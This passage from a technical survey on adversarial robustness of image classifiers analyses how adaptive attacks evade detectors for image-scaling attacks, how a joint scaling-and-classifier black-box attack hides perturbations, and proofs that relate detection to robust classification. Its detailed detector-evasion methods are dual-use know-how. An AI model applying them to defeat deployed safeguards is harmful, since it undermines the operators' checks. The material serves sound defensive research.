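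The strongest evidence for detectors comes from a defense by Yin and colleagues that Tramèr and colleagues attacked but did not completely break. It uses a separate detector for each class, trained to reject altered images from the other classes. Tramèr and colleagues expected it to withstand their attacks because its design was simple and its original evaluation was careful. The table gives robust accuracy, roughly the share of images on which the attack fails, at a false positive rate of 5%.

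| Version of the defense | Inventors' attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier followed by the detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Detectors that also choose the label | 55% | 37% |

Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times reduced accuracy by only one more point, so Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely to fall much further. The remaining 37% is probably real protection, but it is lower than the robust accuracy of a single classifier after ordinary adversarial training. On this evidence, a defender would have done better to strengthen the classifier.

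Lapid and colleagues reported an improvement from training on adaptive attacks in 2024, whereas 25 rounds of retraining had barely helped the log-odds detector. This may be because the log-odds detector received only 20 numbers per image, ten logits with noise and ten without, and an attacker can control all of them. But ME-Net's results are a reason for caution about any defense trained on its inventors' own attack, because training on a weak attack can leave the model exposed to stronger ones. A newly designed attack from an independent team would be a better test.

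Evaluation methods still varied in 2025 and 2026. The tests in *Learning to Verify* are close to those Carlini and Wagner recommended. The 2025 survey of vision defenses reports results for the hidden-neuron detector, but not against white-box attackers. Earlier results give little reason to expect the detector to perform as well against them.

### Adaptive attacks on scaling detectors

An adaptive attacker can calculate where the two frequency detectors from 2023 check for the peaks of an image-scaling attack. Quiring and colleagues tried one adaptive attack on each detector.

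The attacker targets the peak-spectrum detector by making an ordinary image-scaling attack and then multiplying the spectrum around the expected peaks by a factor below 1. For the peak-distance detector, the attacker leaves the real peaks unchanged and adds decoy peaks in the corners of the sections the detector divides the spectrum into, so that the brightest points appear in the wrong places.

The table gives results for attacks that replace the whole picture. The detection rates are estimates based on the accuracy figures that Quiring and colleagues published. Image quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the attack image and the source, so higher values mean the attack is harder to see.

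| Attack | Accuracy | Estimated detection rate | Attack success | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks unchanged | 99.9% | 100% | 100.0% | 23.5 dB |
| Peaks reduced to 40% | 92.1% | 88% | 92.0% | 19.3 dB |
| Peaks reduced to 20% | 63.1% | 45% | 83.7% | 18.0 dB |
| Peaks removed | 33.4% | 0% | 72.6% | 17.0 dB |
| Weak decoys | 61.9% | 43% | 99.3% | 19.4 dB |
| Medium decoys | 50.3% | 25% | 97.7% | 18.2 dB |
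| Strong decoys | 37.6% | 6% | 90.1% | 16.2 dB |

The estimates are necessary because this test used unequal numbers of attack and harmless images. A detector that missed every attack and passed every harmless image would have an accuracy of 33.4% only if about a third of the images were harmless. That matches a test on all 585 attack images and half of the 585 harmless ones. On this basis, an accuracy of 63.1% means that the detector caught about 45% of attacks.

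Quiring and colleagues note that if an attacker removes the peaks completely, a defender could reverse the threshold and raise the accuracy to 66.6%. But the reversed rule would also flag every harmless image, so it would reach that accuracy only because two thirds of the test images were attacks. A second threshold for unnaturally weak areas would make more sense, though an attacker could then reduce the peaks to a normal level instead of removing them.

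Reducing the peaks makes the attack less successful and degrades the images. At 20%, attack success fell to 83.7%, by a fairly lenient measure that compares the classifier's five most likely labels for the adaptive and the original attack image. Quality fell from 23.5 to 18.0 decibels, which means that the typical difference from the source rose from about 17 to about 32 brightness levels per pixel. The images lost brightness and contrast, and the scaled pictures became mixtures of the source and the target.

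The copied spectra explain the mixture. With nearest-neighbor scaling at a ratio of 3, the change to the large image has nine copies of the spectrum of d, the difference between the target and the scaled source. Scaling adds the copies together again and divides by nine:

d̂ = (1/9) · (sum of the nine copies)

If the attacker reduces the middle of each of the eight outer copies to 20% and leaves the central copy unchanged, the sum falls from 9 units to 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6, so only about 29% of the difference in broad light and dark areas survives. The wolf keeps its fur and outline, but its shading moves back toward the sheep's. This calculation ignores the source photograph's own content at those frequencies, which is usually weak.

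The attacker could restore the shading by strengthening the central copy, but that would make the wolf's shading visible in the large image. The two conditions conflict, as in the second toy example. The attacker may be able to reduce the conflict by choosing a sheep photograph whose broad light and dark areas already resemble the wolf picture's, so that d contains little shading to hide. Quiring and colleagues paired their images at random, so their results do not measure how much this would help.

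Decoys interfere with the attack much less. Each decoy lies halfway between expected peaks, at a frequency that scaling turns into a fine checkerboard pattern. The pattern barely affects the shapes that the classifier recognizes, which may be why 99.3% of attacks still worked with weak decoys. The large images lost some brightness and contrast, but their content remained clear.

Hidden backdoor triggers were even easier to protect from detection, because a small trigger leaves only weak peaks to hide. Reducing the peaks to 20% cut the peak-spectrum detector's estimated detection rate from 81% to about 23%, while the backdoor's success rate stayed at about 77%. Image quality was still 34.4 decibels, much better than in any of the attacks that replaced the whole picture. The weakest decoys reduced the peak-distance detector's detection rate to zero.

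Ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, was a less effective counterattack. At a quality setting of 50, both detectors remained more than 96% accurate on whole-image attacks, and only 24.3% of those attacks still worked. Backdoor triggers survived compression better, with a success rate of 74%, and the peak-spectrum detector's accuracy fell to 70.9%. The detector caught about 57% of the triggers, by the same estimate as before.

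### The case for comparing pixels

Quiring and colleagues conclude that their spatial methods, which compare pixels, remain robust when the attacker knows about them, but they did not test this with new adaptive attacks. For the rescaling check, they argue that an attacker cannot hide anything in the enlarging step, because enlarging uses every pixel of the small image. If a large image of a sheep shrinks to a wolf, the enlarged copy will also show a wolf and so differ from the original. They inspected the code of three image libraries and found that the enlarging algorithms worked as they expected. For the clean filter, they rely on experiments from 2020, in which an attacker could defeat the filter only by making visible changes.

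The argument is convincing when the attacker wants to replace a sheep with an unrelated wolf. The score then measures the difference the attacker wants to create, at least if the defender compares individual pixels. A histogram discards pixel positions, which an attacker might exploit. An attacker can also lower the score by aiming for a smaller change. Faint blends and small hidden triggers had already largely defeated the rescaling check based on pixel differences, though nobody had designed them to evade it.

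The patch-based filters catch some of these triggers, but Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might avoid them by spreading a trigger over several patches, an attack they left for later work. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who needs to change the scaled image only slightly, as in a joint attack on the scaling step and the classifier.

They recommend combining frequency and spatial methods because each covers a weakness of the other. This is sensible for whole-image attacks, because hiding the peaks does not make the wolf look more like the sheep. But their adaptive experiments attacked only one frequency detector at a time, never the combination. The robustness of the combination remains untested for small triggers, where both kinds of method are weaker.

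## Tests in which the attack targets scaling and classifier together

An attacker can get a photograph of a cat labeled "dog" by adding a slight disturbance that reaches the classifier intact, without hiding a whole picture of a dog in the photograph. A vulnerable scaling algorithm lets the attacker hide this disturbance. In 2022, Gao and colleagues built a joint attack on scaling and classifier that does this using only the labels that the pipeline returns.

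### Searching with labels alone

The joint attack builds on two older black-box attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. In HopSkipJump, the attacker starts with any image that the system labels "dog" and moves it toward the cat photograph until it reaches the boundary where the label switches to "cat". They then try many small random changes and note which label each one gives. They reverse the changes that give "cat" and average them with the rest to estimate the direction that leads most directly away from "cat". The attacker takes a step in that direction, moves back toward the photograph, and repeats the process from a closer point. In Sign-OPT, the attacker also uses random changes, but to find the direction in which the boundary is nearest.

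These random changes become inefficient when a scaling step comes first. If the system shrinks a 672 × 672 photograph by nearest-neighbor scaling, it reads one pixel in nine. On average, eight ninths of the squared length of a random change falls on pixels that cannot affect the label. The estimated direction therefore contains a lot of noise on those pixels, and each step makes the visible change larger than necessary.

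Gao and colleagues therefore draw the random change, u, at 224 × 224 pixels and carry it back to the large image. An exact method would look for the large change U that minimizes

‖g(X + U) − (g(X) + u)‖₂²

This is itself a small image-scaling attack. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) write in the slides for their conference talk, *The Interplay Between Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Systems*, that an attacker would have to solve about a thousand such problems for every step of the search, and that each problem would take a thousand steps.

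Their shortcut is to compute the gradient of this expression once and use it as the large change. With the scaling step written as L · X · R and no filter, the gradient at U = 0 is

−2 · Lᵀ · u · Rᵀ

The transposed matrices distribute each value in u over the pixels from which the scaling algorithm would compute it, in proportion to their weights. With nearest-neighbor scaling, only the pixel that the algorithm reads in each block changes, and the other eight stay the same. The factor of −2 makes no difference, because u is random and the attacker sets the length of the change separately.

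The shortcut doesn't reproduce u exactly for every algorithm, but it doesn't need to, because u is random. In a comparison on 50 face photographs with 10,000 queries each, the shortcut's changes had a scaled L2 size of 1.72, compared with 1.68 for the exact method.

### What the attacker gains

In the main test, Gao and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs at 672 × 672 pixels, the bilinear scaling algorithm from OpenCV, and a ResNet-50 classifier. They compared three versions of HopSkipJump. The first attacked the classifier alone with small images, the second attacked the whole pipeline with ordinary random changes, and the third was the joint attack. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with a scaled L2 size of at most 1.0. The published table does not name its dataset, but these should be the ImageNet figures because the separate results for faces are very different.

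| Queries per image | Classifier alone | Whole pipeline, ordinary random changes | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33% | 36% | 74% |
| 15,000 | 45% | 50% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 53% | 60% | 90% |

Sending large images to the whole pipeline helped little until the attacker also accounted for which pixels the scaling algorithm uses. Sign-OPT gave similar results. At 20,000 queries, its success rate was 51.6% against the classifier alone and 86.3% in the joint attack.

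A short calculation that goes beyond the one in the paper explains most of the gain. Suppose a change δ to the small image makes the classifier output "dog". If the attacker submits the small image directly, the scaled L2 size is ‖δ‖. If they instead copy δ into the pixels of the large image that nearest-neighbor scaling reads, the change has the same length, but dividing by the scaling ratio of 3 gives ‖δ‖/3. The attack is therefore three times smaller by this measure, although the classifier receives the same disturbance.

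For other algorithms, let w be the list of weights that produce one output pixel. As long as the algorithm does not use any source pixel twice, the attacker's gain is

gain = β · ‖w‖₂

Nearest-neighbor scaling has a single weight of 1, so the gain equals the scaling ratio, β. An algorithm that averages a 2 × 2 square has four weights of ¼, so the weight vector w has Euclidean length ½ and the gain is β/2. Area scaling gives each of the β² pixels in a block a weight of 1/β², so w has length 1/β and the gain is 1. The attacker then gains nothing from the scaling step.

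OpenCV's bilinear algorithm acts like nearest-neighbor scaling at ratios of 3 and 5, so the predicted gains are 3 and 5. The table compares the perturbation sizes that Gao and colleagues published. The first four rows give medians after 20,000 queries, and the last gives a single example from a white-box attack on an adversarially trained classifier.

| Test | Ratio | Classifier alone | Joint attack | Measured gain |
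|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 3 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, Sign-OPT | 3 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Faces, HopSkipJump | 3 | 3.58 | 1.17 | 3.1 |
| Faces, HopSkipJump | 5 | 3.58 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| One ImageNet example, white-box | 3 | 17.44 | 5.84 | 3.0 |

The agreement suggests that the joint attack makes the classifier hardly any easier to fool. A median change of 0.28 at a ratio of 3 becomes a disturbance of about 0.84 in the small image, not much less than the 0.94 that the ordinary attack needed. The joint attack instead makes a disturbance of that size easier to hide. An ordinary attack would reach roughly the same 90% success rate if it were allowed a change three times as large.

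The gain also depends on measuring changes by their Euclidean length, which favors an attacker who alters few pixels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker gets no comparable benefit when the measure is the largest change to any single pixel.

Both ratios tested, 3 and 5, are odd whole numbers, the most favorable case for an attack on OpenCV's bilinear algorithm. At a ratio of 4, the algorithm averages 2 × 2 squares, and the formula predicts a gain of 2. An attacker who can choose the image size would choose a better ratio. In the test on faces, the classifier judged whether a person's mouth was slightly open. With 10,000 queries and a limit of 2.0, the attack on the classifier alone succeeded 10.8% of the time. The joint attack raised the success rate to 59.6% at a ratio of 3 and to 90.4% at a ratio of 5, which requires a system that accepts images 1,120 pixels wide.

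### Hiding a finished adversarial example

Gao and colleagues also tested the cruder two-stage procedure, in which an image-scaling attack hides an adversarial example generated in advance. Even when the adversarial example was made with 20,000 queries, the two-stage attack did worse than a joint attack that used 5,000.

They explain that black-box adversarial examples usually lie just past the boundary between classes. An image-scaling attack makes the shrunken image closely resemble its target but not match it exactly, so the result may fall back on the original class's side. At 20,000 queries, the median ordinary attack has a scaled L2 size of 0.94 and changes each color value by only about 0.6 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Xiao and colleagues allowed their image-scaling attack an error of about 2.55 levels per pixel. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change can therefore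 leave the photograph as it is wherever the disturbance is below 2.55 levels, which stays within the allowed error but loses most of the disturbance the attack was supposed to hide.

The attacker can set a stricter tolerance. With nearest-neighbor scaling and no filter, they could even copy the disturbance exactly into the pixels that the scaling algorithm reads. By the calculation above, the median change would then be 0.94/3, or 0.31, close to the joint attack's 0.28. The wide gap in the experiment is therefore probably due to imprecise hiding rather than a basic limit of the two-stage plan.

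Precision is harder when a filter comes before the scaling step, because the attacker cannot reverse the filter exactly. Gao and colleagues found that, in this setting, the two-stage attack did worse when they spent more queries on the adversarial example. More queries bring the example closer to the decision boundary, where a small error is enough to restore the right label. They suggest that hiding a finished image works only if the classifier would misclassify it by a wide margin, as with a photograph of another animal or a high-confidence Carlini-Wagner example.

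### Why a rescaling check misses the attack

The three detectors in *Decamouflage* all check for signs of a second picture, but an image made by a joint attack contains only one picture, such as a cat, with a slight perturbation.

A flat gray image shows how much the rescaling score changes. Suppose the ratio is 3, the system uses nearest-neighbor scaling, and the detector enlarges the small image by copying each pixel into a 3 × 3 block. The attacker changes every pixel that the algorithm reads by c levels. In the enlarged copy, all nine pixels of each block have the changed value, while in the attack image only one has it. The other eight pixels differ by c, so the mean squared difference is

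MSE = (8/9) · c²

If an image-scaling attack replaces the gray with content that is 80 levels darker, c is 80 and the score is about 5,700. If a joint attack changes each color value the scaler reads by 2 levels, the score is about 4. That change has a scaled L2 size of roughly 1.0, the limit in the main test.

On a flat image, a detector could notice even a score of 4, because the score would otherwise be zero. Photographs score much higher because they have edges and textures that shrinking destroys. The harmless photographs that Kim and colleagues used to set their thresholds averaged 219, with a standard deviation of 218. Replacing the image's content, which changes it by 80 levels, pushes the score far above their threshold of 1,715, while the joint attack adds less than 2% of one standard deviation to the score.

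In a real photograph, the change can also interact with detail that is already there. These effects mostly cancel if the change and the detail are unrelated. In the worst case for the attacker, the change lines up perfectly with the lost detail, and the score of an average photograph would rise by about 60, little more than a quarter of the standard deviation.

The median joint attack at 20,000 queries is smaller still, with a scaled L2 size of 0.28, or about half a level per color value read. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so an attacker could produce a change of this size by moving about 30% of those values by one level, which would add about 0.3 to the rescaling score.

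Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because a threshold low enough to catch the attack would flag harmless photographs almost as often as attack images. The minimum filter has the same problem. Its scores for harmless photographs averaged 1,952 with a standard deviation of 1,543, and a change of 2 levels on the gray image adds less than 2 to the score.

Gao and colleagues found this overlap. They published histograms of the rescaling scores for harmless photographs and for joint attacks, using the mean squared difference and SSIM. In the histogram of squared differences, the two groups covered the same range, and the researchers describe them as indistinguishable. They report similar results for the minimum filter but do not show them.

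### Why the spectrum shows no clear peaks

A joint attack's change still lies on the grid, so its spectrum repeats too, but the copies are very faint. For irregular changes of 2 levels, the earlier noise calculation gives a typical height of about 450 where peaks should appear. The background of an ordinary photograph there was roughly 19,000, about 40 times as high.

The size of the change is only part of the reason. A disturbance that fools a classifier usually raises some pixels and lowers others, so much of it cancels at the expected peak positions. If the attacker instead raised every pixel on the grid by the same 2 levels, the change would have the same Euclidean length, but the peaks would have a height of about 100,000, well above the background. However, this would only make the small image slightly brighter, which would seldom change the classifier's label.

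The example spectra that Gao and colleagues published fit this explanation. The image-scaling attack's spectrum has visible extra peaks, while the joint attack's spectrum looks like that of the harmless photograph.

### How far the published evidence goes

Gao and colleagues say their attack evades all three *Decamouflage* detectors. The histograms and example spectra support this, but they are weaker evidence than a measured detection rate. The paper gives no threshold or false positive rate for these tests, and it shows only examples of the spectra. The researchers also limit their claim about the rescaling check to "sufficiently small" changes.

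A classifier that is harder to fool would force the attacker to make larger changes. In the white-box example against the adversarially trained classifier, the joint attack had a scaled L2 size of 5.84. If the attack changed only the pixels that the scaling step reads, the change averaged about 11 or 12 levels, which would add roughly 120 to the rescaling score of a flat image. This is about half the standard deviation of the score for harmless photographs, so a single rescaling check would still miss most such attacks, although the score would rise more than in the black-box test. Gao and colleagues say that their white-box attacks also evaded all the existing detectors, but they give no detection rates.

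The comparison of scores covers finished attack images, but the images an attacker sends during the search can be much cruder. In one published example, the scaled L2 size was 92 after 100 queries, 5.12 after 1,000 and 0.28 after 10,000. A system that checks every incoming image might flag some of the early ones even if it cannot detect the final one, though this depends on the attacker's starting image.

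The two frequency detectors from 2023 find weak traces better than the peak count does, but they appeared after this attack, and Quiring and colleagues did not test them on it. The peak heights calculated above suggest that both detectors would have difficulty with it, because they need the expected positions to stand out from the rest of the spectrum.

Their success with faint blends does not show that they can detect joint attacks. When two unrelated photographs each have a brightness standard deviation of 60 levels, blending one into the other at 30% opacity changes pixels by about 25 levels, more than ten times the 2 levels in a joint attack at the limit of 1.0. The change also consists of broad light and dark areas, which produce strong peaks, while the disturbance in a joint attack need not have any.

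### Evidence that a better detector might use

Although these scores fail, the large image may still contain evidence of the attack. In a harmless photograph, the pixels that the scaling algorithm reads should be no rougher than their neighbors. A joint attack disturbs only the pixels the algorithm reads, so a detector could compare them with the other pixels in the same image. It would then not have to compare photographs that naturally differ in roughness, such as one of foliage and one of a clear sky.

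Suppose a detector subtracts from each pixel the average of the pixels around it, and in a harmless photograph the results have a standard deviation of 10 levels, or a variance of 100. If an attack changes the pixels that scaling reads by 2 levels, in a pattern unrelated to the photograph, the variance at those pixels rises to about 104 and hardly changes elsewhere. With 50,176 pixels read, and assuming the results are independent and normally distributed, chance would typically move the measured variance by only about 0.6, so the difference of 4 would be easy to detect. The margin would be smaller in real photographs, because sharp edges produce extreme values and neighboring pixels are related.

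For the median attack at 20,000 queries, the same calculation shows that a change of half a level adds only 0.3 to the variance. An increase that small could occur by chance even under these favorable assumptions.

An attacker who knew about this comparison could add equally strong noise to the pixels that the scaling algorithm ignores. At a scaling ratio of 3, all nine pixels in each block would then be equally rough, but the length of the change would triple, which would cancel the entire gain from the joint attack. A detector that attackers can evade may therefore still be useful if evading it removes what they gained from the scaling step.

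Gao and colleagues accept that a learned detector, trained to recognize the disturbance, might catch their attack. They left this untested but describe how an adaptive attacker with white-box access could respond:

maximize J(F(X + Δ), y) − γ · ℓ(X + Δ) subject to ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here J is the classifier's error on the true label y, ℓ is a quantity that becomes small when the detector is wrong, and γ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading the detector. Learned detectors have done poorly against adaptive attacks on the classifier alone, which is a reason to expect this attack to work. But the attacker also has to keep the change to the large image small and avoid making the grid pixels stand out, and the published tests don't show how much that would hinder the attack.

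A detector for ordinary adversarial examples could also examine the small image after scaling. The joint attack disturbs that image nearly as much as an attack on the classifier alone, with a median disturbance of 0.84 compared with 0.94. Gao and colleagues tested only detectors designed for image-scaling attacks, so their results provide little evidence about this option.

### The dispute over scope

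Quiring and colleagues excluded the joint attack because they were studying attacks that work on any model, which is sensible for some uses. Someone who plants images in a public dataset may not know which model will later train on them, and cannot send 20,000 queries to a model that has not been trained yet. A person checking such a dataset therefore has good reason to worry more about hidden pictures and backdoor triggers than about joint attacks.

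The distinction is less helpful for a deployed classifier, because the operator wants to catch any altered image that will be mislabeled. Quiring and colleagues conclude that attacks that modify the entire scaled image can be detected reliably. A joint attack can also modify the entire scaled image, though only slightly, so a reader could easily apply the conclusion to this case, which the experiments did not include.

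In their talk, Gao and colleagues trace the problem to assumptions that defenders copied from attackers. The inventors of image-scaling attacks chose to hide unaltered pictures of another class, which made the attack more impressive because it needed no knowledge of the model. Defenders then built detectors for these hidden, unaltered pictures. Researchers who studied adversarial examples usually let the attacker alter the classifier's exact input, and their defenses ignored flaws in the scaling step. Each restriction made sense for demonstrating one weakness, but a defense that relies on it does not cover an attacker who knows about both weaknesses.

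For scaling, the formula for the attacker's gain supports Gao and colleagues' advice to "fix bugs, not attacks", since an algorithm that weights pixels equally removes that gain whatever the attacker hides. The classifier's own weakness remains, and they concede that research on adversarial examples is still at the stage of fixing attacks.

### Changes that take effect only after a transformation

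An attacker can also use the scaling step as a trigger. *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a single change to an image that has different effects depending on how the image is then transformed. In one example, the classifier gives the right label at about the original size, but gives wrong labels chosen by the attacker when the image is scaled to about half or about twice that size. In other examples, the trigger is a brightness adjustment called gamma correction, or JPEG compression at a quality setting within about one point of 80.

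These changes can't rely only on pixels that a scaling algorithm ignores, because enlarging an image uses every pixel, and so does gamma correction. Repairing the scaling algorithm might therefore not stop this attack. A defender who tests an image only at its original size would see the right label and have no reason to be suspicious.

A more natural test would compare the classifier's labels for an image at several sizes, since the attack in the first example depends on those labels being different. One of the sizes would have to trigger the attack, and the classifier would have to label harmless photographs consistently across the same range. If the attacker wants the wrong label only at the size the system uses, the defender also needs a size at which the right label returns. The test could also catch a joint attack, because shrinking the large image by another ratio samples different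 pixels and may lose the perturbation.

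## Proofs about how hard detection is

Experiments can show that a particular detector fails against a particular attack, but not whether a better detector is possible. Proofs can address that question by relating detection to a task whose difficulty researchers understand better. One such task is robust classification, which means labeling altered images correctly without the option of rejecting them. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε can build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, though the classifier may be far too slow to run.

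### From a detector to a classifier

The theorem treats the detector and classifier as one system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust to changes of size up to ε on a photograph x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within distance ε of x. The first condition excludes a system that rejects everything. The distance can be any measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Euclidean distance and the largest change to a single pixel value both satisfy it.

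Take ε = 8/255 and measure the largest change to any pixel value, so that ε is 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Suppose the detector is robust on a photograph x of a cat up to this size. An attacker changes x by at most 4 levels and submits the result, x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
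2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within 4 levels of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, x′, and outputs the label of x′.
3. If there is no such image, it outputs a random label.

In the first case the label must be "cat", because x̂ is within 8 levels of x and the detector never accepts a wrong label there. In the second case the search cannot come up empty, since x itself lies within 4 levels of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image first, but by the triangle inequality

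d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255

A pixel that started at 100 might be 104 in x̂ and 108 in x′, but it can't be more than 8 from its original value. So x′ is also within the range where the detector accepts only the label "cat", and the classifier answers correctly. The third case never arises for this photograph. The same argument works for every photograph on which the detector is robust, so the classifier is robust on at least as large a share of photographs. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

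Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier robust to 4 levels, a defender can build a detector robust to 8 by rejecting any image that has a differently labeled image within 4 levels of it. If this detector accepted an attacked cat as "dog", every image within 4 levels of the attacked image would also have the label "dog". But one of those images is halfway back to the original, and the classifier must label it "cat" because it is within 4 levels of the original. However, this detector also rejects ordinary photographs that are close to a boundary between classes.

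### A check on published claims

Tramèr compares two hypothetical defenses for CIFAR-10, a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes of 4/255 and a detector with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8/255. A specialist would immediately doubt the claim about the classifier, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. By the theorem, the claim about the detector implies the claim about the classifier, apart from computing time. It therefore deserves the same doubt, although researchers had generally assumed that detection was easier.

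Many papers report error rates instead of robust accuracy, so Tramèr converts them with a lower bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate)

For example, a 2021 detector for CIFAR-10 had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks up to a Euclidean length of 4.0, and used a classifier with a 5% error rate. These rates add up to 44%, so the implied classifier would be at least 56% accurate against changes of length 2.0. The best known classifier reached 10% accuracy at that length.

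He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the best then available. The table shows five of the 14. In the third column, the first figure is the size of change used to test the detector. The second is half that size, which the implied classifier would withstand.

| Detector | Images | Size of change | Implied accuracy, at least | Best classifier at the time |
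|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 / 2.1 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 / 1.35 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | Largest change, 20/255 / 10/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Log-odds | CIFAR-10 | Largest change, 8/255 / 4/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 / 0.5 | 67% | 54% |

Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case, though some of the inventors may not have meant them that way. An implausible figure is therefore a sign that the test was too weak to support a general claim, but the measurements may still be correct.

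A plausible figure does not show that a detector works. The log-odds test was one of the two detectors whose figures passed the check, but an adaptive attack later evaded it every time.

Robust classifiers have since improved, so some old claims about detectors look less extraordinary. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed the classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 was 75.28% accurate against changes of 8/255, and the newest entries in that category dated from 2024. The Mahalanobis detector's figures imply a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255, where the attacker can change the image more, so they still exceed the best result listed. The comparison even favors the classifiers, because the leaderboard includes some trained on extra data. A claim of 90% for a detector at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy at 8/255, nearly 15 points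 above the leaderboard's best.

On ImageNet, the 30 classifiers on the leaderboard averaged 46.69% accuracy under attack at 4/255. Bunzel's chart captions give a range of 26% to 64%, but the upper end is uncertain because the CIFAR-10 caption also stops at 64%, well below the 75.28% Bunzel reports elsewhere. An early detector in Tramèr's survey implies a classifier with 76% accuracy at 5/255, above that whole range even though the changes to the images are larger. The ten most robust ImageNet classifiers label only about 78% of unaltered images correctly, so to reach 76% under attack, such a classifier would have to resist attack on nearly every image it gets right.

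### Limits of the theorem

The second step of the construction may be impossible to carry out. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. If each can take nine levels, from four below its current value to four above, the search covers up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A search guided by gradients would be faster, but it might miss the accepted images, and then the guarantee would fail. Tramèr considers an efficient version of this construction implausible.

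Tramèr argues that a highly robust classifier would be surprising even if it were slow, because nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into that much robustness. He argues that the limit seems to be a lack of data, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. His construction uses no training data beyond what the detector needed. The argument is reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it is not part of the proof, and he acknowledges that the question is open.

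The definition of robustness is also strict, because it counts an image that evades the detector as a failure even if no attacker could find it. A detector could therefore be useful without being robust in this sense if evasive images were hard enough to find. In adaptive tests, however, attackers have usually found them with ordinary methods.

The theorem concerns every change within a bound, so it does not conflict with the success of detectors that look for a hidden second picture. The 2023 frequency detectors were not designed to stop small changes that fool the classifier, so their high detection rates do not show whether classification is robust.

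The proof also applies to the full-size photograph X and the whole pipeline F, with the scaled L2 size as the distance. A detector that caught every joint attack up to a size of 1.0, with few false alarms, would yield a slow classifier for large images that was robust up to 0.5. The ImageNet classifier in the table was 54% accurate under attack at 0.5, and it should do about as well on large images behind a scaling algorithm that weights all pixels equally. A detector of joint attacks with a robust accuracy of 90% would therefore have implied a major advance in classification.

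A detector that caught only changes confined to the pixels the scaling algorithm reads would not have this implication, so the theorem does not rule out a detector that removes the attacker's gain from scaling.

The theorem does not cover attacks confined to a small patch when the size of a change is measured by the size of the patch. Changing one corner of an image takes a small patch, and so does changing the opposite corner afterward, but a single patch covering both changes would fill most of the image. The sizes of the two small patches can therefore add up to less than the size of the single patch, which violates the triangle inequality that the proof relies on.

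### Detection compared with mitigation

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether a defender can give correct answers to adversarial inputs even when nobody can detect them. They model defense as a three-round exchange. A trainer sends a model f to the attacker, the attacker sends back a batch of inputs, and the defender responds. In defense by detection, the defender either flags the batch or keeps f's answers. In defense by mitigation, the defender computes new answers and may also flag the batch. Both kinds of defender may only rarely flag ordinary inputs, and the answers to any batch they don't flag must be mostly correct.

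The attacker can alter inputs without limit, but its computing time can grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The trainer is honest and can keep some information secret.

For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a detection defense exists exactly when a mitigation defense does. A defender who can detect attacks gets a mitigation defense by returning the classifier f's answers together with the detector's flag. A defender who has a mitigation procedure can detect attacks by running it and flagging the batch if its answers differ from f's too often. This works because each input has only one right label. If both sets of answers are mostly right, they mostly agree, and if f is wrong where the mitigation procedure is right, they disagree.

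This construction is efficient, unlike Tramèr's, but it proves less because a mitigation defense can still refuse to answer. A defender who flags an attacked picture of a cat meets the requirement without producing the label "cat". Tramèr's classifier has to produce that label, which is why it needs the slow search.

The equivalence does not hold for generative tasks, in which an input can have many right outputs. Two good descriptions of the same photograph may share hardly any words, so a difference between two models' answers is not evidence of an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

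In this task, questions have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to a question is also a harder question. A model trained on K examples can answer questions up to a level of roughly K. The attacker starts with an easy question and keeps feeding the model's answers back to it as new questions until the model fails, which takes on the order of √K rounds. The attacker then encrypts the question the model failed to answer. Half of all ordinary questions are encrypted too, so the detector cannot identify this one as unusually hard. The mitigation defense instead collects on the order of √K new examples, which lets it answer questions slightly harder than any the attacker can produce.

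The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist. One is a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, with keys tied to identities. Another is a short proof that anyone can check but reveals nothing beyond the truth of a statement. The third is a digital signature scheme in which nobody without the key can produce a new signature, even after seeing others. Cryptographers consider such assumptions reasonable, but the task is artificial. The result shows that detection and mitigation can differ in difficulty, but it doesn't establish that they do for image captioning or vision-language models.

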